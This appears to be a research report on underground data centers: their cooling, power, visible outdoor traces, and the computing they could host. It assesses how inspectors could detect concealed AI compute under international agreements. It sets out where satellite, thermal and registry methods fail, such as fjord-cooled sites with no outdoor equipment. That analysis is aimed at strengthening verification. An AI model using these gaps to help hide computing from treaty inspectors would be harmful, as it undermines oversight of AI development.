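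Converge Digest's *Bluebird expands its underground data* reports 6 MW of underground generators after the latest expansion. If that means three 2 MW machines with one in reserve, the site can draw about 4 MW, which would run around 2.6 MW of computers at Bluebird's PUE of 1.5 to 1.6. Air moving up the shaft at 10 metres a second would have to be warmed by 27°C to carry away 4 MW, which is high but possible for air leaving a chiller. The mine's ordinary ventilation may also remove some of the heat. One shaft of this size is therefore enough for a few megawatts, and a much larger site would need several.

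Todd Murren, Bluebird's general manager, told Data Center Knowledge that chillers run more efficiently in steady mine air than in very hot or very cold weather. But mine air at 18°C is never cold enough to replace the chillers, whereas a surface plant can use free cooling in winter. Bluebird's PUE is about the same as the industry average, so moving the chillers underground has protected them physically but hasn't obviously saved energy.

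### Is the equipment visible on Google Maps?

Greg Cantrell, Bluebird's facilities manager, told Fierce Network in October 2023 that an underground data center's cooling and power equipment isn't visible on Google Maps, unlike a surface site's. Murren had already made the same point to Data Center Knowledge, whose article describes a satellite view showing only a track into the ground, with "no surface infrastructure at all".

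Cantrell's claim is probably true of Bluebird's own machines. Bluebird, now called Bluebird Fiber, still lists all its critical infrastructure as underground, and its transformers are in underground vaults. The claim isn't true of all underground data centers, because the chillers and generators at LightEdge's site in the same state are visible from the air.

The Data Center Knowledge article describes a bare satellite view of Bluebird, but also a shaft that vents hot air above ground. An opening 4 m wide would span eight pixels in a satellite image with half-metre pixels, enough to show that something is there but not what it is for. Either the writer overlooked the opening, a cover hid it, or the image was older than the shaft.

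An analyst who found the opening would still have to work out which tenant it served, because other businesses store documents and cheese in the same mine, and refrigerated cheese stores also give off heat. Bluebird's exhaust should be warm all year, which an infrared camera might detect. But Cantrell has a point about security, because nobody can count Bluebird's chillers from above to estimate its load.

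### How large an opening would 20 MW need?

Bluebird's method becomes harder as the load grows. Suppose 20 MW of heat leaves a mine in air that warms by 15°C. By the heat formula, the flow is

**20,000 ÷ (1.0 × 15 × 1.2) ≈ 1,100 cubic metres a second**

At 10 metres a second, a reasonable speed for a large air tunnel, this airflow needs a cross-section of about 110 square metres. Miller says the pillars at SubTropolis are 40 feet apart and the ceilings 16 feet high, so one passage there has a cross-section of about 60 square metres. The air leaving a 20 MW site would fill almost two such passages, and the incoming air would need about as much space again. The exhaust could instead leave through nine shafts like Bluebird's or one shaft 12 metres across.

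Faster air needs a smaller opening but much more fan power. Doubling the speed to 20 metres a second would halve the cross-section, but it would roughly quadruple the pressure lost to friction in the tunnel, and so the electricity needed to overcome it. Staff also could not work safely in wind that strong.

If water carried the 20 MW out instead, dry coolers on the surface would have to move the same 1,100 cubic metres of air a second. A site of this size therefore needs either a large group of fans outdoors or very large air openings, and an analyst should look for both.

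### Tencent's tunnels in Gui'an

Tencent dug the space for its Qixing data center itself, which let it build for air cooling. Construction in Gui'an New Area, near Guiyang, ran from September 2017 to July 2020, and the tunnel excavation took four months, according to the Guiyang Municipal People's Government's *Gui'an's Tencent Qixing Data Center wins National Quality Engineering Award* (2024). The tunnels have more than 30,000 square metres of floor space and room for 50,000 servers.

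Most of the site's planned capacity is outside the mountain. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) puts the whole site's capacity at 300,000 servers, with one-sixth in five tunnels. Tencent may have installed fewer.

Official accounts don't give the power in megawatts, but two rough estimates are close. At an assumed 400 watts each, 50,000 servers would draw 20 MW. The second estimate is based on electricity savings. *数据安全，贵州给你百年承诺* (2026), an article in the provincial newspaper Guizhou Daily (贵州日报), reports that the site's PUE of 1.1, against a much higher national average, saves 40 million yuan a year. At an assumed price of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that is 100 gigawatt-hours. Xinhua gives an average PUE of 1.73 for most new Chinese data centers, which is 0.63 higher than the site's. Dividing the savings by that difference gives about 160 gigawatt-hours a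 year for the computers, or 18 MW on average. The reported savings may, however, include servers outside the tunnels or assume a full site.

Outside air cools the tunnels without reaching the servers. The contractor's case study, Vertiv's *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心*, describes indirect evaporative coolers, in which warm air from the servers passes along one side of a set of plates while outside air passes along the other. In warm weather, the cooler also sprays water on the outside-air side, and evaporation makes the plates colder than the outside air. The outside air carries the heat away and is often damp when it leaves.

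*Gui'an data center wins Tien-yow Jeme Civil Engineering Prize* (Guiyang Municipal People's Government, 2024) describes large vertical shafts that carry the heat out and use the chimney effect to reduce the load on the fans. The warm air rises because it is lighter than the cold air outside. In a shaft as tall as the hill (100 m), air 15°C warmer than outside would produce a pressure of about 60 pascals, enough to accelerate still air to 10 metres a second. Pushing air through the coolers typically takes several hundred pascals, so the fans still supply most of the pressure.

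Evaporation also reduces the airflow needed, so the openings can be smaller. Outside air that enters at 22°C and 60% humidity and leaves saturated at 28°C carries away nearly three times as much heat per kilogram as air that warms by 15°C without taking up water. Removing 20 MW of heat would then take about 400 cubic metres of air a second instead of 1,100. Coolers of this kind usually run without water in winter, so a tunnel site may not produce the winter plume that Pionen's cooling towers did.

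Outside air probably enters through the portals, although neither Vertiv nor the city government gives its route. DCD's *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*, written during construction, describes five entrances about 15 m high. If each were 10 m wide, one would have a cross-section of 150 square metres, more than the 20 MW example needs even with dry air. Tencent expected outside air to cool the site for 70% of the year, which suggests that the site also has some refrigeration for the warmer months.

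Xinhua reports that a ministry inspection recorded a maximum PUE of around 1.1, whereas Vertiv gives 1.10 as the lowest design value. As the supplier, Vertiv had an incentive to quote the best figure it could, so the yearly average is probably a little above 1.1. That would still be far lower than Bluebird's, mainly because Tencent can do without chillers for most of the year.

The site's five portals, as tall as a five-storey building, would be easy to see, and Xinhua has published an aerial photograph of the site. The shafts must also open to the sky, though the official descriptions don't cover what stands at the top. Vertiv still advertises the site's "high concealment", with the core equipment inside the mountain, and Xinhua writes that from a distance it looks no different from natural caves.

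Guizhou plans to encourage more sites like this one. *何以中国·青绿人间丨喀斯特群山筑算力高地 绿电托举数字新局* (任, 2026), a report from the state broadcaster China National Radio, lists cave-type construction among the methods that the province's 2026–2030 digital plan promotes. The province is also surveying suitable spaces, and Guizhou Daily reports that about 150 of some 230 shelters are still usable. The shelters date from the Third Front, a Cold War programme that moved Chinese industry inland. Converting one would cost about 40% as much as new construction.

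According to the newspaper, ten conversions by 2030 could hold 200,000 standard racks and 400,000 servers. China usually counts a standard rack as 2.5 kW, so the sites could draw 500 MW in total, or 50 MW each. If each server draws 400 watts, the total could be only 160 MW, or 16 MW per site. One argument in the article for cave sites is that an Amazon outage in the Middle East in March 2026 showed how vulnerable outdoor air-conditioning units and generators are. Operators who share that concern may put such equipment inside the rock, as Bluebird did, so inspectors would have to look for air openings as well as chillers.

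### Intacture: a "water-free" data center in a working mine

Intacture is in the San Romedio mine in Val di Non, where the company Tassullo still extracts dolomite. The project is a partnership between private companies and the University of Trento, and Italy's EU-backed recovery plan covers about a third of its €50.2 million cost. The University of Trento's *Intacture, the Natural Home of Data* (2024) announced the project in October 2024, and ServerNews' *Первый ЦОД, построенный в действующей шахте, открылся в Доломитовых Альпах* (2026) reported the official opening in June 2026.

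By late October, Campanella was describing Intacture as a place for AI supercomputing 100 m underground (*Intacture, in Trentino il data center dentro una miniera attiva*, 2026). Il Post's *In Trentino hanno messo un data center dentro una montagna* (2026) gives a depth of 40 m. The two writers may have measured from different points, but the difference matters little for cooling.

The often-quoted capacity of 5 MW is a maximum. Chapman (2024), in *A Look at the World's First Data Center in an Active Mine*, gives the plan as 5 MW and about 1,000 racks, or 5 kW per rack. According to *Data center in Trentino dentro una miniera nel 2026*, a forum post that quotes the project's website, the site would reach 5 MW only after expansion. 9colonne's *Italy's first underground mine data center opens in Trentino* reports that the builders have already dug an extra tunnel for this expansion. The power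 installed at the opening was therefore probably below 5 MW.

9colonne's *Trentino to host first data center in a mine* reported that the site would use rock at 10 to 12°C and a refrigeration system to cool its servers without water. "Without water" most likely means only that no water evaporates. The design PUE is below 1.25.

As at Boyers, the rock can take only a small part of the heat. Based on the same limestone figures, about 2 square kilometres of wall would have to be kept 10°C warmer than the mountain to still be absorbing 5 MW after a year of operation.

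The refrigeration system must therefore release most of its heat elsewhere. Mining Digital's *Can a 5MW data centre thrive in a mine* reports that other parts of the mine reuse this heat, for example to warm stored produce. The neighbours store apples, sparkling wine and cheese, which mostly need to stay cool, so they are unlikely to want several megawatts of heat all year.

The alternative is to release the heat into the outside air. At full capacity and a PUE of 1.25, the site would have to release up to 6.25 MW. Without evaporation, that would take about 520 cubic metres of air a second, warmed by 10°C, flowing through either dry coolers on the surface or openings in the mine. More than 80% of the data center is underground, but the part above ground could hold dry coolers. Zazoom's *Nella miniera della Val di Non nasce un modello territoriale* (2026) describes the surroundings as an industrial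 area with sheds, transformers and fences, but does not mention cooling equipment.

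## The sites compared, and what shows from outside

None of the eight operators publishes how much power its computers draw, so the table uses the closest figures available.

| Site | Running, leased or installed | Possible | Heat sink | Temperature in and out | Cooling equipment outdoors | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, Norway | About 40 MW online, July 2026 | 80 MW under contract, up to 400 MW planned | Fjord | Seawater 8–9°C in, 20°C out (2021) | None reported | 132 kV connection for 80 MW, transformers inside the mountain |
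| Rennesøy, Norway | 16.5 MW installed, October 2024 | 29 MW expected in 2029 | Fjord | Seawater 8°C in, about 18°C out | Cooling plant on the quay, no chillers | Grid, plus ten generators outdoors |
| Boyers, Pennsylvania | 12.6 MW leased, March 2026 | 15.5 MW | Outside air, with an underground lake | Lake water 14°C in, outflow not published | Chiller plant | Generators for about 22.5 MW |
| Pionen, Stockholm | 0.8 MW installed | No expansion announced | City heating network | Network water 35–50°C in, up to 70°C out | Cooling towers, possibly still there | Not published |
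| LightEdge, Kansas City | 1.5 MW planned for the first phase, 2013 | Not published | Outside air | Not published | Chillers in a yard | Two substations nearby |
| Bluebird, Springfield | About 2.6 MW (estimate) | Not published | Outside air | Mine air 18°C in, outflow not published | Top of one shaft | Transformers and generators underground |
| Tencent, Gui'an | Not published | About 20 MW in the tunnels (estimate) | Outside air | Not published | Five portals and the tops of the shafts | Not published |
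| Intacture, San Romedio | Not published | 5 MW after expansion | Almost certainly outside air | Not published | Not published | Not published |

*The eight sites compared. Figures come from operators, owners and suppliers unless marked as estimates.*

The Lefdal figure is from 3i's *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026), a merger filing that the investor's lawyers sent to Norway's competition authority in July. It lists 80 MW reserved by customers, with about 40 MW each online and under construction. 3i Infrastructure reported 37 MW in operation in March, so either the site grew slightly between March and July or the lawyers rounded up the figure.

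Whether a site has open water explains most of the differences in outdoor equipment. Lefdal and Rennesøy can pass all their heat to the sea, so neither has chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers outdoors. The closed lake at Boyers can't shed several megawatts of heat, so Iron Mountain also has chillers on the surface. Pionen relies on a heating network to take its heat, but the network doesn't need all of it in summer. The other four sites depend on outside air, which requires either fans in a yard or large openings in the rock.

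What is visible from outside therefore depends more on the heat sink than on the depth of the rock or the size of the load. LightEdge planned for 1.5 MW and has a yard of chillers visible in aerial photographs, while Lefdal has more than 25 times that capacity online and no outdoor coolers.

### How observers size an ordinary data center

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, keeps a public database of large AI data centers and estimates the power of many of them from satellite images. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group wants to know a site's power first because it can use that figure to estimate computing and cost. He says cooling is a useful clue when nobody has published the power.

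Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the procedure. Analysts first confirm that a building is a data center by looking for three features together: cooling units around it or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation. They then identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans and the area each unit covers. This works best with images in which a pixel covers 30 cm or less. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts those measurements into a cooling capacity per unit. Two formulas give the power:

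**IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**total power = IT power × peak PUE**

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same units remove. Peak PUE is the site's maximum total power divided by its maximum IT power, and it is usually a little higher than the yearly average. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. It gives no fixed value for the overhead but places cooling capacity between IT power and total power, so the overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE.

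At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and used a model to estimate 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 211.7 MW by the industry's rule of thumb. If the cooling is 1 to 1.2 times the building's IT power, the IT power would be 175 to 210 MW.

Few estimates will be that close. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model gave between 77% and 118% of it, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this comparison overstates the model's accuracy. It is more useful to know that an estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the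 time. For an estimate of 40 MW, that range is 29 to 56 MW.

Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They were air-cooled units, which remove much less heat for the same fan area. The method also fails on Amazon's standard data centers, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside.

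The method only works once a site has been found. In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing. By 3 December 2026, the estimate was 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI warns that many sites under 100 MW may be missing, and all eight underground sites are currently below that size.

### What the method would return for Lefdal, Boyers and Pionen

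| Site | Units to count | IT power by the method | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal | None | No estimate | About 40 MW online |
| Boyers | Chillers, number not published | 7–10 MW, if there are ten of 1 MW each | 12.6 MW leased |
| Pionen before 2014 | Towers with 1.5 MW of capacity | 1.1–1.5 MW | 0.8 MW installed |
| Pionen now | The same towers, or none | 1.1–1.5 MW, or no estimate | 0.8 MW installed |

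*Epoch AI's cooling method applied to three underground sites, with an overhead between 1 and 1.4. The ranges do not include the model's own error.*

The method doesn't work for Lefdal because the site has no outdoor chillers to count. The closest equivalents are the twelve heat exchangers that BeBeez describes, which are visible only from inside the mountain. An analyst who already knew about the site could instead divide its 80 MW connection by the default peak PUE of 1.4, which gives 57 MW of computers. That is too high if about 40 MW is online, but it is better than having no estimate.

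An above-ground site in the same country makes a good comparison. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, has one at Øvrebø in southern Norway. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates its IT power at 42 MW, based on satellite images, company statements, press reports and the cooling model. That is almost the same as Lefdal's online capacity.

An analyst could count the chillers at Boyers from above. If there were ten chillers of 1 MW each, the estimate would be 7 to 10 MW, somewhat less than the capacity customers lease. The lake would not distort the estimate much over a year, but over a week it could absorb the heat while the chillers were idle.

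An analyst might also notice that the chiller plant at Boyers is too large for the buildings around it. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this kind of mismatch as evidence. Cooling towers are common on very large American commercial buildings and rare on others, so a group of towers beside a small building looks out of place. Chillers with no large building next to them are even more unusual and suggest that the load is underground.

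At Pionen, the method would have overestimated the computers' power use before 2014, because Bahnhof had installed nearly twice the cooling it needed. The model is also built for much larger equipment. If the towers are still there, counting them would give the same estimate today, even though most of the heat now goes to the city's heating network. The method measures only installed cooling, because a photograph can't show whether the fans are running.

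### Why construction is easier to see than operation

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined what ordinary satellite photographs show about large data centers. Its main case was a 100 MW site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that builders had not finished the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna also moved its completion date from late 2025 to December 2026.

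The study concludes that such images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, and are poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations aren't already known. It lists the stages an analyst can follow, from land clearing through foundations, steel, roof and cladding to the cooling and electrical equipment. Most of these stages don't happen outdoors when an operator fits out an existing mine. At Lefdal, builders are adding about 40 MW without a new foundation or roof that a satellite could photograph.

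Satellite images could not have been used to check ABB's early forecast of 200 MW at Lefdal, because they would not have shown that the underground halls were still mostly empty. At Ajman, free satellite images were enough to correct the developer's account.

### What thermal satellites measure

A thermal satellite records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off. Hotter surfaces give off more, so the image can show where the chillers and transformers are and which ones are running.

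In December 2025 the British company SatVu published a thermal image of a bitcoin miner's data center in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covers 3.5 m. According to SatVu (2025), the image shows rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and which parts of the site are active or dormant. A count of cooling units would not show which parts are active. SatVu doesn't convert the heat into megawatts, however. The site was also an easy test, because it is one of the largest in the United States and its equipment is in the open.

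SatVu also describes the image as near-real-time, which is doubtful. The company's first satellite stopped working in late 2023, and its second, HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the image was probably about two years old when SatVu published it. HotSat-2 offers the same resolution, so inspectors could now request new images of a suspect site.

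The chiller plant at Boyers should show up well in such an image. Each chiller is about the size of a shipping container, three or four pixels long, and a group of ten would make a warm patch that grew or faded with the load. Bluebird's shaft would be harder to spot because it is only 4 m across, about the area of one pixel. The satellite would mostly detect the warmed rim or grille, because air itself gives off little radiation at the wavelengths these cameras use. Repeated images of the same point on cold nights would give an analyst a better chance of detecting the shaft.

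Heat released into deep water is much harder to detect by satellite, because infrared radiation doesn't pass through water and the satellite records only the surface. Teague and colleagues calculate that on most open coasts, warm water released about 35 m down mixes with so much cold water that the surface temperature changes by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. In calm water, 150 MW could warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer when the upper layer doesn't mix with the water below, so lakes and sheltered inlets are more promising places to search. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 km from a Korean nuclear plant, but that plant generates about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface.

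HotSat-2's sharp images don't solve this problem. Teague and colleagues explain that an accurate sea temperature requires measurements at two longer wavelengths, which together correct for water vapour in the air. The satellites that take these measurements have far larger pixels, and even Landsat 8's thermal pixels are 100 m across.

### Traces that physics forces

All the heat that leaves a site enters it as electricity or fuel. A load of tens of megawatts therefore needs a high-voltage connection or a power plant, whatever the heat sink. A mine that no longer produces ore, such as Lefdal, would otherwise have no obvious need for a 132 kV supply.

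Outdoor transformers can also show how much power a site could take. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. The Federation's study inferred that a third, about as large as the second, could also supply roughly 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. Lefdal's new transformers are inside the mountain, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

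The grid company's meters still record the load. Koopmanschap and Barten say to look for high, continuous consumption that barely changes between day and night. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories have a similar pattern, so an inspector would need to account for each such customer individually. The inspector would also need the grid company's cooperation to get the records.

National electricity totals are too coarse to show what a single site uses. The Norwegian Government's *A data centre industry for a greener future* gives two official figures for data center use in 2024. One is 1.5 terawatt-hours, about 41% of an estimated 3.7 terawatt-hours for all digital infrastructure. The other is 2.5 terawatt-hours. The two figures may use different definitions of a data center, but the gap between them equals a constant load of about 110 MW, more than Lefdal would draw with all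 80 MW running.

A site with its own power plant wouldn't appear in the grid's records, but it would have more heat to reject. A 40% efficient gas plant gives off 60 MW of waste heat for every 40 MW of electricity, mostly through hot exhaust stacks, and it needs a steady supply of fuel.

Digging a new site produces rock that has to be hauled away. Bahnhof took 4,000 cubic metres out of Pionen, or about 430 truckloads at 25 tonnes each. Tencent's tunnels have more than 30,000 square metres of floor. If they average 10 m in height, the contractors removed about 800,000 tonnes in four months, or around 270 truckloads a day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that various methods of detecting underground construction are already in use. These methods would help little at Lefdal or Boyers, where miners had removed the rock decades before the data centers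 were built.

Seawater cooling also needs an intake, an outfall and pipes across the shoreline. Laying them takes boats, divers and work on the beach or quay, all visible from a satellite or to a passer-by. Much less is visible afterwards, although Rennesøy's cooling plant still stands on the quay.

The physical needs of the Lefdal data center explain its 132 kV supply, the two pipelines from the fjord, the flow of about 0.9 cubic metres of warm seawater a second at 40 MW, and the arrival of servers, spare parts and staff. The site has about 47 staff, according to the merger filing. Few other businesses in an old mine would need all of these things, though each has an innocent explanation on its own.

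### Traces left by law and customers

Most public information about these eight sites exists because the operators obey the law and want customers. According to the merger filing, about 98% of Lefdal's clients have their headquarters outside Norway, and they include companies that train AI models. To sell to these clients from a remote fjord, Lefdal has to publish its address, capacity and cooling system. The best figure for its running capacity is public only because its owners were selling shares. A state that used a site for its own computing would have no reason to publish any of this.

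Backup generators belong in this group too. Computers can run without them, but customers pay for protection against power cuts. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity often matches a site's peak power but is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. At Boyers, the generator capacity fits the published 15.5 MW. However, an inspector who finds no generators can't rule out a data center.

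Operators also need permits for generators, because diesel engines pollute the air. A permit records what an operator may install, and images can show whether the operator complied. According to the Federation's study, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

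Nobody can check Rennesøy's discharge permit from the air in the same way, because it limits the flow and temperature of water. The county governor's office has figures for the site's normal load and flow that the public can't see, so an agreement that gave inspectors the full permit files would be useful at sites like this one.

Norway has also required data center operators to register since 2025. The regulation, *Forskrift om datasenter* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2024), requires each operator to report the physical location of its data centers, the electrical power it subscribes to and its expected start date, and to report any change within two weeks. It applies to every company that sells data center services, and to in-house data centers above 0.5 MW. *Datasenternæringen i Norge* (Fafo, 2026), a study by a Norwegian research institute, counted 115 registered data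 centers on 7 August 2026. *3i Infrastructure Buys Majority Stake in Norway's Lefdal Mine Datacenter* (Oladimeji, 2026), an article on the commercial directory Baxtel, gives 97 for the whole country, so the register probably includes sites missing from the industry's own listings.

Norway's data center rules became stricter on 1 July 2026. *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026), by the law firm CMS, explains that operators must now register the owner of the building and keep records of where each customer's equipment is. Norwegian police and security authorities can demand those records under certain conditions, but foreign inspectors can do so only if an agreement gives them that right.

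The register also leaves out some data centers that matter for verification. The *Electronic Communications Act (Ekom Act)* (2024), as translated by the communications authority, Nkom, excludes the internal data centers of the defence sector, the police and the Police Security Service. Such exemptions are normal in peacetime law, but they cover some of the bodies most likely to run a secret site. An inspector could use the register to rule out known commercial sites, but not as a complete list of data centers.

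Energy rules add two more records. Since April 2025, anyone planning a new data center above 2 MW in Norway has had to analyse whether others could use its heat, and the energy regulator must approve the analysis before construction starts. The analysis would give an inspector early notice of a lawful project and a description of its heat. The EU requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed power to report their total energy use, IT energy use, water intake and the heat they pass on to others each year. It exempts data centers that serve only defence and civil protection.

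Pionen and Intacture are both in the EU and probably large enough to have to report their energy use, though Intacture may not have installed 500 kW yet. Lefdal and Rennesøy are far larger, but Norway isn't an EU member, and its government had not decided whether to adopt the directive when it published its data center strategy. Lefdal and Rennesøy, which have the least outdoor equipment to count, may therefore have no duty to report their IT energy use, which would show how much computing they do.

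## How much AI computing could be cooled at hidden sites of this kind

A site's cooling limits its computing, because nearly all the power an AI chip draws turns into heat. Verification papers usually measure computing in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data center chip introduced in 2022, whatever hardware provides it. Dividing a site's IT power by the power needed per H100 gives the number of H100s it could run. Published figures for the power per H100 range from about 1.0 to 1.6 kW, depending on what they include.

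### From megawatts to chips

An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but its server also powers ordinary processors, memory and fans. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives the rating of an eight-chip server as 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip. Training jobs draw about 80% of that, or about 1 kW per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip, which is close to the server rating. Teague and colleagues include the switches that connect the servers and arrive at about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. Parshall's highest figure, 1.6 kW, is the 1 kW of actual draw plus 60% for cooling.

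The figure of 1.6 kW per H100 works for an analyst who has only an electricity meter reading, but it assumes ordinary air conditioning. Parshall equates 32 MW at the meter with about 20,000 H100s. At Lefdal's PUE of 1.15, the same power would run nearly 28,000 H100s, because seawater cooling leaves more of the electricity for the computers.

IT power excludes cooling, so 1.3 to 1.5 kW is a reasonable range for converting it. The table's last column uses 0.85 kW, a figure for newer chips.

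| Site | IT power | Status | H100s at 1.3–1.5 kW | H100-equivalents at 0.85 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pionen | 0.8 MW | Installed | 530–620 | 940 |
| Boyers | 15.5 MW | Possible (12.6 MW leased) | 10,000–12,000 | 18,000 |
| Rennesøy | 25 MW | Possible | 17,000–19,000 | 29,000 |
| Lefdal | 40 MW | Online, July 2026 | 27,000–31,000 | 47,000 |
| Lefdal | 80 MW | Under contract | 53,000–62,000 | 94,000 |
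| Lefdal | 400 MW | Planned | 270,000–310,000 | 470,000 |

*AI chips that each site's power and cooling could serve. Nobody has installed these numbers of chips there.*

The table counts all the megawatts as IT power. If Lefdal's 80 MW also has to cover cooling and losses, the computers get about 70 MW, enough for 46,000 to 54,000 H100s. Air-cooled halls would need new pipework before they could take the newest servers.

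The 0.85 kW comes from Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center now running. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site, which uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, has 1,246 MW of IT power and computing equal to 1,475,000 H100s. Parshall gives an even lower figure, 0.66 kW, for one liquid-cooled Nvidia server, though that figure excludes the network.

The power needed per H100-equivalent is still falling. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW at Google's Nebraska site, or 1.2 kW each, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, or 0.44 kW each. At the 2028 ratio, 80 MW would support about 183,000. An operator could double the computing in a cavern by replacing the servers, without adding a pump or warming the fjord any further. Even with a correct measurement of the heat, an inspector would need to know which chips were inside to detect the change.

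A state that can't buy Nvidia's chips would get much less computing from the same cavern. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 MW of IT power for AI but only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If the 7% refers to the whole 286 MW, each H100-equivalent needs 2.8 to 3.7 kW, depending on which recent estimate of Colossus 2 they used. At that rate, 80 MW would support only 22,000 to 29,000 H100-equivalents.

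Chip counts estimated from measured heat also tend to be too low. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If an inspector measured an average of 40 MW of heat at an outfall, the site could have 50 to 67 MW of equipment.

### Treaty limits, a 100,000-chip run and the largest data centers

Whether these numbers are large depends on what an agreement forbids. The strictest proposal is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of extinction risk from AI. As Parshall describes it, a cluster can go unregistered only if it stays below 16 H100-equivalents, or below a matching limit on memory. Sixteen H100s with ordinary cooling draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American homes. Pionen, though small, could run more than 30 times the limit. The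 rock hardly matters for cooling 16 H100s, because about 0.6 litres of water a second would carry the heat away, and an ordinary building could release it through a few air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten list two looser proposals that set limits in operations per second. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence at 10¹⁷ and ban anything above 10¹⁹. *Keep the Future Human* would set those levels ten times higher. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so each limit can be converted into a number of H100s.

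| Yardstick | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, registration | 16 | About 0.02 MW |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 100 | 0.13–0.15 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human*, licence | 1,000 | 1.3–1.5 MW |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10,000 | 13–15 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | 100,000 | 130–150 MW |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |

*Proposed limits and the largest current site. Power is for H100s at 1.3–1.5 kW, except for Colossus 2.*

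Proposals also limit the total number of operations in a training run, which brings in time:

**training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)**

Parshall assumes that an H100 achieves 40% of its maximum speed at 8-bit precision, or about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Running without interruption, 0.8 MW of H100s would take 24 to 27 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level above which MIRI's draft bans training. A 15.5 MW site would take four to five months to reach 10²⁶. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set the limit at 10²⁷, which an 80 MW site would take eight to nine months to reach. A bunker the size of Pionen would therefore matter a great deal under the MIRI draft but hardly at all under the other two proposals.

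Teague and colleagues based their analysis on a run using 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the world's largest AI data center in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. None of the eight sites could power 100,000 actual H100s today. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Lefdal's contracted 80 MW would come within 6% of powering 100,000 H100-equivalents.

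Lefdal is small compared with the largest AI data centers. The 80 MW it has sold is about 6% of the IT power at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind Amazon's site at New Carlisle, but Epoch AI has since raised its estimate by 300 MW. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracked in July amounted to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's total. That implies a world total of roughly 44 million, so 94,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.2% of it.

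A state with one hidden data center the size of Lefdal could not keep up in an unrestricted competition to build frontier AI. But if a treaty limited everyone else to a few thousand chips, the same site would be one of the largest in the world.

### What the verification papers say about underground sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an early paper, called infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because their chips give off so much heat. It is reasonable to expect this method to work at Boyers, which has chillers on the surface, but not at Lefdal.

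Teague and colleagues compare underground sites with sealed capsules on the seabed, and think a state would prefer land mainly because maintenance is easier there. During 54 days of training the Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on the chips that 80 MW could support would stop roughly once an hour. Technicians often have to reseat a cable or clean a fibre by hand, which they can do in a mine but not in a sealed capsule. Unlike a mine, an underwater site also requires pressure vessels and undersea power cables, which only a few dozen shipyards and ships can make or lay.

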